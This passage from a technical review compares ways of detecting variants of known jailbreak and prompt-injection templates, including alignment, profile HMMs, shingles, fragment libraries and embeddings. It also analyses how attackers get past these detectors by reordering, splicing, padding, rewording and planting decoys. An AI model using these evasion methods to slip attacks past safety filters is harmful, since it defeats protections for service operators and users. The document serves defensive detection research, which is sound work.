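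McGhee (2007), in *Pairwise Alignment of Metamorphic Computer Viruses*, reduced each virus to its sequence of operation codes, the parts of its instructions that tell the processor what to do. McGhee gave a symbol to each of the 36 most common codes, which made up about 99.3% of all the codes in the samples, and then aligned viruses from three construction kits, programs that generate new versions of a virus. Another student, Srilatha Attaluri, built profile HMMs from the alignments.

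The profiles made no errors in preliminary tests on two of the kits, PS-MPC and VCL32. But McGhee had only 30 viruses from PS-MPC and 10 from VCL32, and neither kit reorders subroutines. The third kit, NGVCK, does reorder them, and McGhee had to rearrange the subroutines in its 200 samples before they would align well. The results then depended on the threshold.

| Threshold for NGVCK | Viruses missed | Harmless files flagged |
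|---|---|---|
| Lowest score of any virus | 0% | 16.95% |
| Second lowest | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| Third lowest | 1% | 6.8% |

Allowing the detector to miss the least typical virus nearly halved the false alarms. A defender who wants to catch every known variant of a jailbreak could likewise get more false alarms, because one unusual variant can lower the threshold for the whole family. These thresholds were based on the scores of the same viruses they were tested on, so a new sample of NGVCK viruses might give worse results.

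In *Profile hidden Markov models and metamorphic virus detection*, Attaluri, McGhee and Stamp (2009) built one profile HMM for each construction kit. They called the results encouraging but said several problems had to be solved before the technique would be truly practical.

Vemparala and colleagues later trained models on the calls that programs make to the operating system while running. Properly tuned profile HMMs always outperformed ordinary HMMs trained on the same calls. Ordinary HMMs ignore where in the sequence a call occurs, so this result supports keeping track of position. But a record of a running program leaves out inserted code that never runs, and there is no comparable way to remove filler words from a prompt.

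### Limits for prompts

About nine in ten of the jailbreak communities that Shen and colleagues found had fewer than nine members, so most profiles would be built from at most eight variants. Eight variants of a 415-word template contain about 3,320 words, but a profile with 415 positions and a 10,000-word vocabulary needs 4.15 million word probabilities, so nearly all of them would come from the pseudocount. The profiles of McGhee's viruses needed probabilities for only a few dozen symbols per position.

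*Behavior-based Malware Analysis using Profile Hidden Markov Models* (Ravi, Balakrishnan and Venkatesh, 2013) reported high accuracy with very few training samples, but it used logs of program behaviour, which repeat a limited set of operations.

A synonym table could make up for some of the missing data. Suppose the defender splits half of the pseudocount at position 1 equally among five unused synonyms of "water". Each would then score 7.4 bits instead of −2.6, less than a word that attackers have already used but far more than an unrelated one. This would also bring back some of d028's false alarms.

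The profile also depends on a good alignment. If the program had placed "small" from variant B in the column for "green" and treated "green" as the extra word, "small" would score 10.7 bits at position 3, as much as a real synonym. Opening a gap before "plants" would also carry a smaller penalty. Light and colleagues warn that a program that builds an alignment step by step can't correct such early mistakes, and that profile HMMs do badly with very different sequences or large gaps.

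Adding more variants to a profile may not help if they differ widely. In McGhee's alignments of rearranged NGVCK viruses, almost 70% of entries were symbols rather than gaps for groups of ten, and that share fell as the groups grew. Vemparala and colleagues note that gaps make a profile more generic. A defender may therefore do better to split a varied family into several profiles, though each would then have even fewer examples.

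A profile HMM also moves through its states in a fixed order and can't go back, so a prompt that swaps the two halves of a template can match either half but not both.

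## What happens when a template is reordered or spliced with another?

A single alignment, like a profile HMM, can match only the parts of a template that appear in the same order in the prompt. Biologists have the same problem with proteins whose parts have changed places. *Benchmarking of alignment-free sequence comparison methods* notes that alignment algorithms assume related parts keep their order, so biologists can't apply them directly to rearranged sequences.

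Suppose a 100-word template has four 25-word blocks, A B C D, and an attacker rearranges them as C A D B without changing a word. An alignment has to keep the blocks in order, so it can match at most two of them (A and B, A and D, or C and D), which is half of the template.

Under d028's scoring rules, A and B earn 150 points but lose 25 for skipping the 25 words of D that now separate them, leaving 125. C and D, with A between them, also score 125. The best result is therefore 125 out of 300, or 0.42, well below the threshold of 0.6. Even with no gap penalty, the score would rise only to 0.50.

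### Counting shared word sequences

A program can avoid this problem by cutting both texts into short overlapping sequences of words, known as shingles, and counting how many they share. "Water the green plants before you lock the door" has seven three-word shingles, from "water the green" to "lock the door". Moving "before you lock the door" to the front removes only the two that cross the join, "green plants before" and "plants before you".

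Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, turned such counts into two ratios in 1997, in order to find web pages that were roughly the same. If *S*(*T*) is the set of shingles in the template and *S*(*P*) is the set in the prompt, then

Jaccard similarity = |*S*(*T*) ∩ *S*(*P*)| / |*S*(*T*) ∪ *S*(*P*)|

containment = |*S*(*T*) ∩ *S*(*P*)| / |*S*(*T*)|

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shingles that the prompt and template share by the number of distinct shingles in the two texts combined. Containment divides the same shared count by the number of distinct shingles in the template alone.

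The 100-word template has 98 three-word shingles. Each of its four 25-word blocks contains 23, for a total of 92, and the other six cross the joins between blocks. Rearranging the blocks destroys only those six. The table assumes that the texts share no other shingles and that none occurs twice.

| Prompt | Shared shingles | Jaccard similarity | Containment | Best single alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
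| Template unchanged | 98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blocks rearranged | 92 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Unchanged template in a 1,000-word prompt | 98 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rearranged template in a 1,000-word prompt | 92 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

Containment is the better measure for a detector because its score doesn't change when text is added before or after the template. Jaccard similarity and similarity based on whole-text edit distance both fall as the prompt grows.

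Counting shingles is also fast. The review *Alignment-free sequence comparison* notes that methods that compare sequences without aligning them usually take time proportional to the length of the text. Alignment time grows with the product of the two texts' lengths.

Broder notes that with one-word shingles, two texts can match perfectly even if one is an arbitrary reshuffling of the other. A harmless prompt with similar vocabulary could therefore score highly. Longer shingles depend more on word order, but with k-word shingles, changing one word can alter up to k of them.

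### MinHash

Comparing full sets of shingles is slow when there are many pairs of texts. MinHash, the sampling method in Broder's paper, replaces each set with a short sketch. It gives every shingle a random-looking number, always the same one for the same shingle, and keeps only the 100 or so smallest numbers from each text.

This works because every shingle in either text is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that the shingle with that number appears in both texts equals their Jaccard similarity. The program estimates that similarity by counting how many of the 100 smallest numbers in the combined sketches appear in both. Broder suggests that 100 numbers are reasonable for practical use and 200 are more than enough. Researchers used the approach to cluster over 30 million web pages.

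Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, used MinHash to group 271,378 distinct texts from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to break into accounts guarded by language models. Checking every pair would have taken about 37 billion comparisons. They used sequences of five characters instead of words, and their goal was to study how players reused attacks, not to detect them.

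*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar search for duplicates in a model's training data. The search uses MinHash to find likely pairs, then checks each pair exactly before accepting it. The check removes false matches but can't recover pairs MinHash missed. The search's cut-off, a Jaccard similarity of 0.95, suits near-identical copies and would be too strict for most jailbreak variants.

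MinHash is less useful for finding a template inside a long prompt, because a fixed-size sketch estimates only Jaccard similarity. In the 1,000-word example, the true Jaccard similarity is 0.10, and a sketch of 100 numbers would typically be off by about 0.03. An estimate of 0.07 would imply a containment of about 0.73 when the true containment is 1. Broder describes a different sketch that estimates containment directly, but warns that it is error-prone when a very short document lies inside a much longer one.

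A detector may not need sketches. A library of 76 templates with 415 words each has at most 31,388 three-word shingles, so a program can store them all, look up each shingle of the prompt, and calculate the exact containment of every template in one pass.

### What scattered word changes do

Replacing scattered words damages shingles far more than moving whole blocks does. If an attacker replaces a share *p* of the words at random, about (1 − *p*)^*w* of the *w*-word shingles survive. The table compares this with d028's scoring rules, assuming that none of the new words is a match in d028's synonym table.

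| Words replaced | Three-word shingles left | Five-word shingles left | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 0.93 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 0.73 |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 0.60 |

Evenly spaced changes lower containment the most. Replacing every third word of the template leaves 67 of its 100 words unchanged but no three-word shingle intact, so containment falls to zero. The alignment score would still be 0.89 if its synonym table listed all 33 replacements, and 0.56 if it listed none. Inserting a filler word between two words of the template also breaks up to two shingles.

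A lower containment threshold would catch some of these variants. Unrelated texts seldom share many three-word sequences, so finding even 34% of a long template's shingles in a prompt would be strong evidence of copying. For a short template, 34% may be only a few stock phrases. Replacing each word with the label of its synonym group before splitting the text into shingles would also help, but only for synonyms listed in the table.

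### Adding up several alignments

A program can combine some of alignment's tolerance for changed words with some of shingles' tolerance for changed order by finding several local alignments and adding their scores. After finding the best alignment, it blocks the grid cells that the match used and searches again. For the rearranged template, one round finds A and B for 125 points and another finds C and D for the same. The total is 250 out of 300, or 0.83, which is above d028's threshold. The program must count each word of the template only once, or a phrase repeated in the prompt could add to the score each time.

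In 2003 Michael Brudno and colleagues published Shuffle-LAGAN, the first method for comparing genomes that explicitly handled rearrangements. It collects local alignments and selects a high-scoring set that follows the order of one genome but may jump back and forth in the other. A prompt detector could follow the order of the prompt and subtract a penalty for every jump within the template. Reading C A D B takes three jumps. With a penalty of five points per jump, the score would be 285 out of 300, or 0.95.

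Profile HMMs have a similar extension. HMMER, a standard program for searching with them, lets a sequence pass through the same profile several times, entering and leaving at different positions. The pieces of a rearranged template could then match in separate passes.

These methods need a rule for how much a small match should count. Samuel Karlin and Stephen Altschul proposed one in 1993 for matches without gaps:

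*T* = Σ ( *λS*ᵢ − ln *Kmn* )

Here *S*ᵢ is the score of match *i*, and the other symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for chance matches. The amount subtracted, ln *Kmn*, is the value of *λS* at which chance alone would produce one match on average. A match with a lower *λS* reduces the total, so the program should leave it out.

Suppose *K* is 0.1, the template has 100 words and the prompt has 1,000. The amount subtracted is then 9.2. If *λ* is 1.45, the earlier value for texts whose words rarely agree, a match must be at least three consecutive words long to raise the total. If *λ* is 0.51, the value for texts that share much of their vocabulary, it must be at least seven. Both match lengths are probably too low for English, where words are not independent.

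### Libraries of fragments

A defender can also store pieces of templates instead of whole ones. LiteLLM's list of phrases and d028's 187 attack sequences already work this way. Moving a block doesn't change the phrases inside it, so d028 would score them the same as before. Only a phrase that crosses a join between blocks would score lower.

*SPIRE* (2025), from the security company ActiveFence (now Alice), describes a commercial library of attack fragments. One language model cuts known attacks into clauses, code blocks and quoted instructions. Another scores the pieces, and the library includes only those the model rates as harmful with high confidence. In the company's example, the library leaves out a bare command to ignore previous instructions, because those words also appear in fiction and teaching, but includes a longer piece that adds a request for confidential data.

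SPIRE first searches a new prompt for exact copies of known attack wording. It then splits the prompt into pieces and compares each piece's embedding with those of the stored fragments. If a score is borderline, another model compares the two texts directly. The company also reviews or replaces fragments that match too many harmless prompts.

The results ActiveFence published from its own tests are weak evidence for fragment libraries in general. The tests showed perfect recall on exact copies of stored fragments, but an exact search should achieve that by design, and no outside group appears to have checked the other figures. *SPIRE* (Simon Segal, 2025), on Alice's website, gives a shorter account without test results.

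SPIRE addresses reordering because it scores each piece by its closest match, regardless of the piece's position in the prompt. But it doesn't add up weak matches, so a prompt made of ten pieces that each fall slightly short of the threshold would go undetected.

SPIRE's caution about short fragments seems justified. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), researchers searched web data for strings typical of prompt injection and confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as injections. The same strings occur in tutorials, software documentation, example code and news articles about such attacks. Longer fragments should cause fewer false alarms, but a small edit is more likely to stop them from matching.

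### Weak matches to several families

Splicing spreads the matching text across several templates. If an attacker takes one 25-word block from each of four 100-word templates, the new prompt contains only 23 of each template's 98 shingles, a containment of 0.23. Alignment scores each template 0.25, so neither method brings any single template near the threshold. However, 92 of the prompt's own 98 shingles are in the library, so a detector could instead count the shingles that occur anywhere in the library. It should use the count rather than the share of the prompt, because padding would reduce the share.

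Detecting a spliced prompt doesn't require working out which template each part came from, which may be difficult. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a conversation can be correctly labeled with several jailbreak techniques. When GPT-5's instructions didn't include the study's taxonomy, it found on average only 22% of the labels at the first of three levels. Techniques are broader than templates, so this is only indirect evidence of how hard it would be to separate the sources of a spliced prompt.

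Pooling weak matches catches more attacks but also stops more harmless prompts. Suppose a library has 20 families, and a harmless prompt has a 2% chance of weakly matching each one. An attack spliced from three families has a 70% chance of weakly matching each of those three. If the matches are independent, a detector that requires one match catches about 97% of these attacks and stops 33% of harmless prompts. Requiring two matches lowers those rates to about 78% and 6%. The attack rates leave out chance matches with the other 17 families.

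| Weak matches required | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 33% |
| Two | 78% | 6% |
| Three | 34% | 0.7% |

Real harmless prompts would probably be flagged more often than this at the stricter settings, because their matches are not independent. A question about system prompts can resemble several families at once, since the families share vocabulary. Also, if ten stored variants contain the same phrase, one stretch of the prompt can produce ten matches, so the program should count each stretch only once.

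The same double counting can happen when a program combines several detectors. For example, prompt-shield takes the highest confidence among its detectors and adds a bonus when others agree. Munirathinam acknowledges that this counts correlated signals twice.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have measured how reordering or splicing affects template matching on prompts, or how pooling weak matches affects recall and false alarms. The closest work is on long documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) hid prompt injections in inputs of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens and found that simple attacks often got past leading defences. This supports the worry that defences miss small attacks in long inputs, but the study did not test template libraries.

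A defender could fill part of this gap by using a program to cut known templates at their paragraph breaks and shuffle or mix the pieces, then measuring the detector's recall on the new prompts at a fixed false positive rate. The defender would also have to check which of these prompts still work on a model, since missing a prompt that no longer works does no harm.

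## Does comparing meaning catch what comparing wording misses?

The methods described so far compare words or characters, so none of them would match "Water the green plants before you lock the door" with "Nobody goes home until every pot on the sill has had a drink". A detector can compare meanings by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

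### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A neural network called an encoder produces the embedding. It splits the text into tokens, computes a list of numbers for each token based on that token and the ones around it, and combines these lists into one for the whole text. Developers train encoders on related texts, such as questions and their answers, until related texts get similar lists. BGE-M3, a multilingual encoder, gives every text 1,024 numbers, whatever its length.

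An embedding can be treated as an arrow from the origin, and two texts are similar if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / ( |*a*| |*b*| )

Here *a*·*b* multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and |*a*| is the length of the arrow *a*. With two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

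The simplest detector embeds every stored attack in advance, embeds each new prompt *x*, and finds the closest stored attack *c*:

*s*(*x*) = max cos( *f*(*x*), *f*(*c*) )

The detector flags the prompt if *s*(*x*) reaches the threshold. This nearest-neighbour rule needs no training beyond the encoder's, but it can only detect prompts that resemble something in the library.

### A library of 13,811 attacks

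*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule with a library of English attacks and incoming prompts in four languages. The researchers started with 15,237 unsafe prompts from the training part of a public dataset, prompt-injection-safety, and removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones. They then kept every prompt that at least one of two guard models classified as unsafe. The remaining 13,811 are complete prompts with their payloads, not bare templates.

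To choose the threshold, they tried a range of values on held-out prompts from the same dataset and kept the one with the highest recall at a false positive rate of no more than 1%. They also set a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages. For the tests, they translated English prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic with Google Translate and with M2M100, an open translation model. The table gives recall with BGE-M3 at a false positive rate of about 1%, with ranges covering the two translators.

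| Test set | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 22.2% | 21.6–22.8% | 20.1–21.1% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 82.9–85.3% | 80.1–87.7% | 78.5–82.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 23% | 14–18% | 17–21% | 17–21% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 3.3% | 5.2–5.8% | 4.5–5.3% | 6.1–6.4% |

The second row is the best evidence for comparing meaning. Russian and Chinese translations share almost no words with the English library, yet the detector caught about four in five attacks. No method based on English wording could do that without first translating the prompt.

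Recall was far lower on JailbreakBench and Aegis 2.0, which cover many kinds of unsafe request. Many of their prompts don't follow a jailbreak template, so these results are weak evidence of how well embeddings recognise variants of known templates. The first row is more worrying because the detector missed three quarters of the attacks, even though the library came from the same dataset and Alanova and colleagues describe that dataset's attacks as fairly uniform.

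The choice of encoder also mattered. The encoder multilingual-e5-large did slightly better than BGE-M3 on safe-guard-prompt-injection in English, with a recall of 95.2%. But on the M2M100 Chinese translations of prompt-injection-safety, its recall was only 4.8%, compared with 21.6% for BGE-M3.

Alanova and colleagues also report AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With BGE-M3, AUC was 0.99 on safe-guard-prompt-injection in English and about 0.62 on Aegis. For the translated versions of safe-guard-prompt-injection, one table gives 0.85 to 0.88 and another gives 0.98 to 0.99. Their detailed threshold results fit the higher figures.

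### One threshold for every kind of prompt

The recall figures above use a separate threshold for each dataset. In English, a false positive rate of 1% required a threshold of about 0.68 on safe-guard-prompt-injection but about 0.8 on the other three. A service with a single threshold could not achieve all four results.

Another experiment by Alanova and colleagues shows what a lower threshold would do. They varied the size of the library, and their results for the full library fit a threshold of about 0.66. These are the English figures:

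| Test set | Recall, quarter of library | False positives, quarter of library | Recall, full library | False positives, full library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety | 94.8% | 63.2% | 98.1% | 80.1% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 82.4% | 0.7% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 62% | 28% | 80% | 55% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.9% | 5.5% | 28.8% | 11.8% |

Because the detector keeps only the highest similarity, adding an entry to the library can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. Quadrupling the library multiplied the false positive rate by about two or more on three of the four datasets. A defender who adds entries therefore has to recheck the threshold.

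Alanova and colleagues then placed the filter in front of three language models and counted how many attacks still succeeded. On average, successes fell by 96.2% on prompt-injection-safety, 50.0% on safe-guard-prompt-injection, 43.7% on JailbreakBench and 18.6% on Aegis.

The first of these figures is misleading. Dividing the number of successful attacks by the published success rate gives the number of attacks that got past the filter. In the translated versions of prompt-injection-safety where any attack succeeded, that number is between 4 and 14 out of 500. The filter must therefore have blocked at least 97% of the attacks in those versions. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was only about 22%, so it was evidently running at a setting that flagged far more prompts. In English, the setting that caught 98% of attacks also flagged 80% of harmless prompts, which would make the filter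 unusable in any service.

### Nearest neighbours and trained classifiers

A detector can also feed the embeddings to a classifier trained on labelled examples to separate attacks from harmless prompts. The classifier can learn which of an embedding's 1,024 numbers matter for this, whereas cosine similarity weights them all equally.

Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) made an early comparison at NVIDIA in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. They used 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 other prompts, and held out 20% for testing. Their nearest-neighbour library included both jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so they gave each new prompt the label of the closest stored prompt.

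| Detector | Encoder | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | NV-Embed | 88.0% | 3.1% |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 86.9% | 2.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | Snowflake | 78.1% | 0.9% |

With the same encoder, the neural network and the nearest-neighbour rule differed by about one percentage point on each measure. The random forest raised less than a third as many false alarms as the nearest-neighbour rule, but it missed more jailbreaks and used a different encoder.

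Galinkin and Sablotny found that their random forests beat several public detectors built on BERT, a widely used language model. They concluded that a general-purpose encoder with a separate classifier works better than training both together, but the public detectors were trained on different data. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), by contrast, a BERT model that learned the representation and the classification together significantly outperformed every other combination.

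Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, made a closer comparison between a prototype-based detector and a classifier. They fine-tuned an encoder to move harmful prompts closer to one another and away from harmless ones, then grouped the embeddings of each class into 4 to 12 clusters and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new prompt's score depends on whether it is closer to a harmful or a harmless prototype, and by how much. The classifier used the same embeddings but also had up to 36,000 more labelled examples to learn from.

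On two sets of prompts, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, the prototypes reached 94.1% and 95.2% accuracy, both 0.3 points below the classifier. On a set of question–answer pairs, they were 1.8 points behind. When Qiu and Li trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on another, the prototypes led by an average of 1.6 points over 12 combinations. But nearly all of this lead comes from the three combinations trained on TomGibbs, by far the smallest dataset. Over the other nine, the average lead is 0.2 points.

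Fine-tuning the encoder mattered much more than the choice between prototypes and a classifier. It raised the prototypes' accuracy by 9 to 18 points and the classifier's by 4 to 13. Both methods did much worse on unfamiliar data, where the prototypes averaged 72% accuracy and the classifier 70%. These results suggest that a defender with a list of known attacks and an encoder that hasn't been fine-tuned would gain more from collecting labelled examples of harmless traffic than from choosing a more sophisticated comparison rule.

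### When the topic outweighs the template

An embedding represents the whole prompt, so it combines the template with the payload. If the library contains a jailbreak that asks how to poison somebody, a parent's question about which garden plants are poisonous may have a similar embedding because both concern poison, even though the parent's prompt uses no template. The problem should be worst for short attacks, in which the payload makes up much of the text.

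Qiu and Li tested a detector on two kinds of harmless conversation from the TomGibbs dataset. When it read each message together with the user's earlier ones, it flagged none of the 168 completely harmless conversations, but it flagged 72 of the 160 (45%) that used harmful or toxic vocabulary for a harmless purpose. This detector had learned to recognise harmful requests rather than templates, so its sensitivity to topic is partly intended.

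The high false positive rate in the codebook study may have the same cause. JailbreakBench pairs its harmful requests with harmless ones on the same themes, and 55% of these harmless prompts scored above the looser threshold.

Adding harmless prompts to the library gives an innocent question something harmless to match, but the prototypes also include harmless examples, and these didn't prevent the 45%. Storing each template with many unrelated payloads would mean its entries share only the template. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, though, each new payload would also bring the library closer to harmless questions on that topic. A classifier could learn to ignore the topic if its harmless examples covered the same topics as its attacks.

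### How padding dilutes an embedding

Padding weakens a whole-prompt embedding in much the same way as it weakens whole-text edit distance. Suppose a prompt has *n* equally long parts, one of which is a stored template, and its embedding is the average of theirs. If the parts are entirely unrelated, their arrows are at right angles to one another. The sum of *n* such arrows, each of length 1, has length √*n*, so its similarity to any one of them is

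1 / √*n*

The similarity is 0.50 with four parts and 0.32 with ten. Under this assumption, a threshold of 0.66 would catch a template that filled half the prompt but miss one that filled a third.

Real encoders seldom score unrelated texts at zero. With BGE-M3, 96% of the harmless English prompts in Aegis had a similarity of at least 0.47 to some stored attack. If any two different parts have a similarity of *r*, the formulas become

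template present: √( (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* )

template absent: *r*√*n* / √( 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* )

The table compares the two cases, using an illustrative value of 0.4 for *r*.

| Parts | Unrelated parts, template present | *r* = 0.4, template present | *r* = 0.4, template absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

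The padded attack now keeps a fairly high score, but long harmless prompts score higher too. At ten parts the gap between them is only 0.09, which ordinary variation between prompts could easily hide. Encoders don't simply average the parts of a text, so the real numbers will differ.

Encoders also have a maximum input length. Two of the four that Galinkin and Sablotny tested process at most 512 tokens, while jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection average 555. Text past the limit doesn't affect the score unless the detector splits the prompt into pieces first.

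*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested a nearest-neighbour filter on small open models, using 74 elaborate attack prompts for each model. With the filter on, about 25–30% of attacks still succeeded against the larger models. Keyword filtering did worse, with up to 42% of attacks succeeding on one model. Long prompts with extended reasoning consistently got past the defences tested. Dilution could be one reason, but such prompts may also be less like the stored attacks, or better at getting the model to comply.

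### Splitting the prompt into chunks

A detector can avoid most of the dilution by cutting the prompt into overlapping chunks, embedding each one and keeping the highest score. The chunks should be about as long as the stored texts, so a 400-word template has to be split before it is stored, as in the fragment libraries described earlier.

Each chunk is another chance of a false alarm. If one chunk has a false positive rate of *f* and the chunks are independent, a prompt with *k* chunks has a rate of

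1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With chunks of 128 tokens that start 64 tokens apart, an average jailbreak has 8 chunks and a document of 10,000 tokens has 156. If *f* is 1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 8% of harmless prompts as long as the average jailbreak and 79% of harmless 10,000-token documents. To keep the rate for those documents at 1%, it would have to flag no more than about one harmless chunk in 15,500. Chunks from the same document tend to resemble one another, so the real increase should be smaller than the formula predicts.

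Chunks also lose context. In the TomGibbs conversations, Qiu and Li compared scoring each message alone with scoring it together with the user's earlier messages. Both versions flagged a conversation if any of its messages scored too high, so they had the same number of chances to be wrong. Scoring messages alone raised the false positive rate from 22% to 51% and lowered recall from 95.8% to 93.7%. It also gave a higher false positive rate at four other stages of the encoder's training, though at the first stage both versions flagged every conversation. Chunks might do worse than single messages, because a 128-token chunk can begin in the middle of a sentence.

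The extra computation is modest. Comparing one embedding with 13,811 stored ones takes about 14 million multiplications, and doing this for 156 chunks takes about 2.2 billion, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds or less. The detector must also run the encoder on every chunk, and because the chunks overlap by half, it processes most of the text twice.

### Which edits each method withstands

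The next table grades each family of methods on the eight kinds of edit from the opening classification. Grades marked M were measured on prompts, and those marked I are inferred from how the method calculates its score. The grades assume that the text is not cleaned or split into chunks, and that the score comes from the single best match, except for the shingle method, which counts matches across the whole library.

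| Edit | Patterns and string comparison | Alignment with synonyms | Profile HMM | Shingles | Whole-prompt embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Poor (M) | Partial (M) | Partial (I) | Partial (I) | Good (I) |
| Padding | Poor (I) | Partial (I) | Good (I) | Partial (I) | Poor (I) |
| Deletion | Partial (I) | Good (I) | Good (I) | Partial (I) | Good (I) |
| Splicing | Partial (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Good (I) | Poor (I) |
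| Reordering | Partial (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Good (I) | Good (I) |
| Character disguise | Partial (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) |
| Encoding | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) |
| Full paraphrase | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Poor (I) | Partial (M) |

Only three of the 40 entries come from measurements, and those three mainly concern prompt injections rather than long jailbreak templates. Two, both for substitution, come from Munirathinam's test on the mostly reworded attacks in deepset. The third, for paraphrase, comes from the translated prompts in the codebook study. Translation changes every word but normally keeps the order of ideas, so a looser retelling in English could be harder to recognise.

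The grades for padding also depend on the length of the stored text and where the filler goes. The "good" grade for a profile HMM applies when earlier variants had padding or deletions in similar places.

Embeddings work best on reordered and paraphrased prompts, where alignment works worst, but alignment copes better with padding. A detector could run both and flag a prompt if either score is too high. If each had a false positive rate of 1%, the pair would wrongly flag between 1% and 2% of harmless prompts, depending on how often they made the same mistakes. They might often share mistakes, since a harmless question about system instructions resembles an attack in both wording and topic.

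## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

Most attacks in the tests described so far came from people who were not trying to avoid the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and edits prompts to get past it. If the detector is open source, anyone can download the code and score a draft prompt before sending it to a real service.

### Twenty reworded commands

Munirathinam tried a small attack of this kind on d028, prompt-shield's alignment detector. Munirathinam took 20 short commands of the kind d028 is meant to flag and rewrote each one to keep its meaning but avoid every word in the detector's 15 synonym groups. A program checked that none of those words remained. d028 flagged 19 of the 20 originals and none of the rewritten versions.

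Twenty pairs are too few to show that the true recognition rate is zero. But a detector that recognised more than about 14% of such rewordings would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all 20.

The attack works because d028 treats any replacement missing from the synonym table as unrelated, however close its meaning. No finite table can list every way of expressing a command in English, since writers can use rare words, figures of speech or a whole phrase in place of one word. An attacker needs only one unlisted substitute for each important word, so the defender would have to list them all. Two unlisted words are enough to hide a four-word phrase, and Munirathinam replaced every listed word.

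Adding the missing words to the table would catch these 20 versions but not the next 20, and it would raise more false alarms. A table calculated from word embeddings would have no such gaps because it would score every pair of words. However, embeddings often place words that occur in similar contexts close together, even opposites such as "follow" and "ignore". Such a table, which Munirathinam did not test, could therefore repeat the mistake of LiteLLM's string comparison.

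Munirathinam also did not send either set of commands to a language model, so we don't know how many of the rewritten commands a model would still obey. The 95-point reduction that the preprint reports in "attack success rate" is a drop in the detection rate. The test covers only short override commands and a single round of rewording. Rewording a whole jailbreak template would take more work because the attacker would have to replace many more words.

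Munirathinam concludes that d028 works against attackers who haven't studied it and that nobody should rely on it alone.

### Learning from the attacker's own samples

A defender could try to avoid the gaps in a handwritten table by having a program learn from attacks. Network security researchers tried this against worms, programs that copy themselves between computers. Their systems compared copies of a worm with normal traffic and extracted a signature, a set of byte patterns that identified the worm. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) describe the first of these systems as highly successful against attackers who did not adapt. No such system was in wide use at the time, so attackers had no reason to vary their worms, and nearly all copies of a worm were identical.

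Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved that an adaptive attacker can force any system that learns attack signatures to make a certain number of mistakes. In their model, a message is an attack if it contains all of *n* particular patterns. The attacker adds decoys so that the learner sees *r* candidates for each real pattern, all of which look equally likely. This leaves *r*ⁿ possible signatures. The learner then labels messages one at a time as attacks or harmless, and finds out the right answer after each one.

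The attacker can choose messages so that each mistake rules out no more than about half of the remaining signatures. The learner therefore makes at least

log₂(*r*ⁿ) = *n* log₂ *r*

mistakes before it finds the right one. The table shows the result for four patterns with 16 candidates each, which makes 65,536 possible signatures.

| Rule for the learner | Mistakes the attacker can force | With *n* = 4 and *r* = 16 |
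|---|---|---|
| Either kind of mistake allowed | *n* log₂ *r* | 16 |
| No false alarms allowed | *n*(*r* − 1) | 60 missed attacks |
| No missed attacks allowed | *r*ⁿ − 1 | 65,535 false alarms |

A learner that may never raise a false alarm must require each candidate pattern until an attack arrives without it. Each missed attack eliminates one of the 60 decoys. A learner that may never miss an attack must flag anything that fits any remaining signature, and each false alarm may eliminate only one signature. Choosing labels partly at random helps a little by halving the bound in the first row.

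A prompt detector for a live service is closest to the second row, because it can allow very few false alarms.

The decoy strategy should work on prompts. Suppose every variant of "water the green plants" that an attacker posts contains "before the kettle boils". A program that builds a profile from those variants would give high scores to the words in that phrase, although the instruction works without it. The attacker could then drop the phrase, and the next variant would score much lower than the family it came from. Correct labels would not prevent this, because all the posted variants really are attacks.

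The theorem covers programs that learn, so it doesn't apply to d028's handwritten table. However, Venkataraman and colleagues say their results extend to other ways of generating signatures from features an attacker can manipulate, and word choice is one such feature.

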